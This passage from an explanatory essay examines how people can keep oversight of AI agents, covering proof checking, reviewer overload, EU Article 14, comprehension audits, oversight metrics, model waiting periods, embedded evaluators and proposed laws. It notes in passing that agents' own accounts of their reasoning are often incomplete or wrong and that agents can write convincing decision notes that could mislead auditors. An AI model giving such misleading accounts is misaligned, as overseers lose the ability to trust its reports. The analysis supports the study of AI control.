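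*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, still nobody had checked this systematically, though Xena gave no reason to expect failures.

Checking the statement can be a lot of work. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. According to Xena, about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. At 300 lines an hour, reading only those lines would take about 19 hours instead of 830, but only an expert can do it.

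The checker can fail too. In 2026, people found a bug in Lean's kernel that affected its guarantee to accept only valid proofs. Independent checkers reduce this risk. Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful machine. The Xena post describes a check of the Fermat proof that ran out of memory and could be finished only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

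### Why most work has no formal standard

Marta's team could use the same idea for parts of its program. When a customer splits a payment between two cards, for example, the two charges must add up to the price:

first charge + second charge = price

A proof could establish this for every possible order, not just the ones someone tested. Marta would read one line instead of the thousands that implement it, but she would still have to notice what the line leaves out. For example, a program would satisfy it even if it charged one card twice the price, refunded the excess to the other card, and recorded the refund as a negative charge.

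Most of what the team wants is harder to state. "Refund the customer promptly" depends on what counts as prompt, on a bank's computers and on exceptions that nobody thinks of until a customer complains. Deciding whether the shop should offer split payments at all means choosing between goals. A sales report may include the claim that customers left because of slow refunds, and logical rules can't settle whether that is true from the sales figures.

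Mathematicians can also draw on Lean's shared library, which took years to build. According to Hales, it contains more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from over 700 contributors, so people can often write a new statement in terms that others have already checked. Most workplaces have no comparable library defining words like "fair", "urgent" or "customer".

Automatic checks are useful even if they cover only some properties. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for properties that need no judgement, which leaves people more time for those that do. But a team may treat everything it can formalise as important and neglect the rest.

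### Are better explanations and interfaces enough?

Some people think reviewers mainly need better tools, such as clearer explanations, fuller logs and a record of the agent's reasoning. A 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers offers some support for this. It found that an AI can reduce overreliance by giving explanations designed to help users verify its answers, expressing uncertainty or criticising its own work.

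But explanations don't always help. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer with an explanation did far worse than people without AI. The explanations didn't prevent this, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused it, because no group saw answers without explanations.

Reviewers can also be given more information than they can use. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the full log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a reviewer half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A short account of the agent's reasoning, written by the agent itself, can't replace the log, because such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

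The same laboratory had a more useful display for another task, which was to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite directions. If they don't, the researcher can see within seconds that something has gone wrong, without relying on the agent's account. Marta could use a similar chart to compare the shop's refunds with the bank's records.

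Some faults do not show even in a good chart. When an agent passes data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but argue that they aren't enough. Reviewers need attention and knowledge to use explanations, and long use of AI can weaken both. An interface also can't relieve the fatigue of a long session or give reviewers expertise they lack.

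## Which laws and company rules could keep people in charge?

Marta's team could adopt any of these review methods, but a competitor that didn't would release its features sooner. A law or an industry-wide rule could reduce the pressure to skip these methods. As of early December 2026, most such rules are still proposals or do not apply yet.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

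- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

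The second item on the list turns a finding from psychology into a legal duty, but the studies of automation bias and of developers who use agents suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. A company might try to satisfy the duty with an on-screen warning. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, it also doesn't specify how much overseers must understand.

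Writing code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not cover Marta's agents or most of the agents that AI companies use to build new models. The Act also excludes military systems.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

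### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies, which typically let an agency use an algorithm for sensitive decisions as long as a person oversees it. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. When a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame an overseer who had no real chance of preventing it.

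Suppose a city is considering software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and 300 of every 1,000 flags are wrong. The council would never let the software act alone, but buys it because a caseworker must confirm each flag. If caseworkers catch a fifth of the wrong flags, they protect 60 people, but 240 innocent people lose benefits they would have kept if the city had not bought the software.

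Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that overseers often fail because of conditions an employer can change. Kasneci and Kasneci, for example, say that human review can fail to provide real oversight if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. This is compatible with Green's proposal, because an agency that fixed those conditions should be able to show better results. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux instead accepts that overseers are fallible and wants institutions to plan for it, as democracies do with officials, for instance by having groups make decisions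 and requiring them to give reasons.

Green's test could also block useful systems if it demanded too much. The fair comparison is with what the agency does now. If caseworkers wrongly stop 15% of claims without software and 10% with it, the city should probably use the software even though the oversight is poor. Reviewers may also do well in a trial and become less careful over the following months, so an agency would have to repeat the test after adoption, for example by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

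Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters. Private companies don't, so a regulator or outside auditor would have to judge their evidence.

### How a comprehension audit would work

The oral examinations that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research would be such a test. In these *comprehension audits*, the work stops if staff can't show that they understand it. The process would run as follows:

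1. Auditors, ideally from outside, join the company for an extended period. They learn its systems and follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases.
2. They pick a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. It may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it.
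3. The auditors study the code, results and records of decisions before they tell the team.
4. They call the team to a meeting of about 90 minutes, at notice too short for the team to catch up on what it doesn't know. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect.
5. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap is enough to fail.
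6. After a failure, the team pauses development, and the company holds back every release or internal use that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its right to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work also goes on hold.

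The audit tests whether people understood the work when they approved it, so they have to say if they learned something afterwards. It does not test whether they made good decisions. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because it can explain exactly what it put off. In the other, a team describes its design well but fails on a follow-up question. A company would learn from an audit whether its staff know enough to oversee their work, but not whether they have the power or motivation to stop it.

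### Cost, gaming and what a sample can show

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months, or 1,000 hours, and take 150 hours of the company's time. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, a small commitment for a large AI company. The estimate leaves out the time auditors need to learn the company's systems. The pilot also would not pause any work, whereas pauses under a binding scheme could cost the company far more than the meetings.

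Auditing everything would be much harder. If a company made 1,000 contributions a quarter, it would need around 90 full-time auditors, all with expert knowledge of the subject. Few such experts work outside the companies they would audit.

Staff could try to cram, rehearse or have AI prepare their answers, but the short notice and follow-up questions should make this difficult. Auditors would also look for evidence created during the work, such as notes on why the team rejected an alternative. Agents can write convincing notes too, so auditors would have to find out who made the decision as well as whether a record of it exists.

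The auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. If a company pays them or can withdraw their access, they risk losing that income or access by giving an important project a failing result. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that companies should not choose their own auditors. They think mandatory standards for all competitors would best protect audits from pressure to weaken them.

A sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. But clean results are less reassuring than they sound. If *n* random audits find no failure, the share of contributions that would fail could still plausibly be as high as

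1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 22 audits this is about 13%, or 130 of the company's 1,000 contributions.

The audits could also protect work that nobody examines, by giving every team a reason to keep understanding what its agents do. That reason is stronger when an audit is more likely. Suppose a team needs 20 extra hours to understand its agents' work and would lose 200 hours if it failed an audit. If auditors choose 22 of 1,000 contributions at random, a team that skips the 20 hours loses an average of only 4.4 hours. The team saves time by understanding the work only if the chance of an audit is above 10%. If auditors instead choose 22 of the 100 most important contributions, the average loss for each of those 100 is 44 hours. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors combine deliberate selection, which would deter carelessness on important work, with random selection, which would show how common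 carelessness is.

People can also understand each part of a system without anyone understanding the whole. One engineer on Marta's team may know the refund code and another the currency code, while nobody knows what happens when a customer is refunded for a foreign payment. Auditors would catch this only if they examined the combined system as a separate contribution.

### What companies could measure

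Audits are expensive, so companies also need cheaper ways to tell when oversight is weakening. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects, including two that deal directly with direction and review.

One is a survey about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. For each decision, staff would report how they oversaw the AI and whether it produced the options they chose from, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. On Marta's team, the survey would show that the engineers choose every project from an agent's list, which their approval records don't show. But the answers would be subjective, and people may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. The results could also reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and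 colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence.

The other measure is to trace how defects got through review. For a random sample of AI-generated work, a company would record who reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the item had, how serious they were and when someone found them. If customers received a wrong refund, Marta's managers could see whether a person had read the change itself or only an AI reviewer's summary of it.

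They would have to interpret the results carefully. Suppose the team reads 500 changes in full and approves another 500 from summaries, and ten defects from each group reach customers. Full reading could still have caught many more defects if the team used it for the riskiest changes. That group may have started with 50 defects, of which the readers caught 40. The measure also misses defects that nobody has found yet. Chan and colleagues expect it to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies. Companies could start with easier ones, such as listing what agents may do without approval and recording how much time researchers spend on review.

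Companies publish some related figures, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measures whether staff understand the work. The closest figure is how often people intervene, but someone who doesn't understand the code can still intervene because a test failed.

Outsiders also need to check how companies interpret their own figures. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere.

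Bodkin and colleagues note that by October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a level at which any of these figures would trigger a limit. The companies' existing commitments to pause or add safeguards depend on what a model can do or how it behaves, not on how well people oversee it. A team could set its own trigger. Marta's managers might decide in advance that if she catches fewer than half of the planted errors in a quarter, they will halve the number of agents until she does better. Without such a rule, they could see her catch rate fall for a year and not act.

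### A waiting period for new models

Another approach is to slow the handover so that people have time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies must slow down enough to steer safely. Under his proposal, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this period substantially.

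Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said this had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days, which the article attributes to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with their rivals.

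A wait delays progress by less than its full length, because the company's older models continue to help with research. Suppose a new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *w* days, the company completes work that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new model, so it loses

*w*(1 − 1/*k*) days

If the new model makes research 50% faster, a 14-day wait costs just under five days and a 90-day wait costs 30.

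The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median estimates, which assume that a company applies the wait to every improvement:

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
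| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. In the same model, postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A limit on all such research would stop a company from shifting the work to other models, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra. The AI Futures Project goes further and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

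The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher, calling the 14-day offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. One 14-day wait per generation would add at most 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months.

What people do during the wait matters just as much for oversight. Two weeks may be enough to run a standard set of tests, but probably not for staff to relearn a program that agents have rewritten. The rule also needs clear definitions. Otherwise, a company could describe a new model as only slightly better, or have it clean up data and call that maintenance. Someone with access to the company's records would have to check these claims.

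### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei wants every leading AI company to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and check whether it follows them. For example, they could search the logs for signs that staff had used a new model for research before its waiting period ended.

This proposal has moved faster than the others. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline implements a voluntary accord from September.

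Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic's commitment nor OpenAI's includes testing what staff understand, though the same evaluators could run comprehension audits. When access is voluntary, the company also keeps the final say, as Anthropic did over METR's review of its August risk report.

### Bills before the US Congress

A law could require access and apply to competitors too. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

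The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions that nobody intended. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

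Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Anthropic handed most of its code-writing to Claude in less time than that. Requiring approval before release would also do little about a model that a company uses only internally, and internal use is where AI helps to build its successor.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting requirements that large companies can afford but new competitors can't. Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

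The objection applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Risk assessments and audits take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of a large company's, though lawmakers could exempt companies that do not build the most advanced models. But a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leading company and lets others catch up.

Companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now.

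Amodei says in his November essay that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He is rejecting two provisions that would be especially useful to AI companies. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both but considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei's position on liability also bears on Green's worry about blame, because under it a company could not escape responsibility just by showing that it had followed the rules and that an employee had approved the work.

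Lawmakers can judge the proposals without determining Anthropic's motives. They can ask who would choose the auditors, who could change the length of the wait, and whether the rules would still bind Anthropic when they cost it money.

### International statements on human control

Governments have also begun to endorse human control in general terms. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. His office said in a statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact does not yet bind any country. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international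 agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

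None of these statements defines control or involvement, or says who would check compliance or what would happen if a country broke its word. Without a definition, an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man could count as involved in the decision to attack. An earlier statement by AI scientists, from a 2024 meeting in Beijing, has a similar gap. It said that no AI system should be able to improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", but Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person doesn't understand what they are approving.
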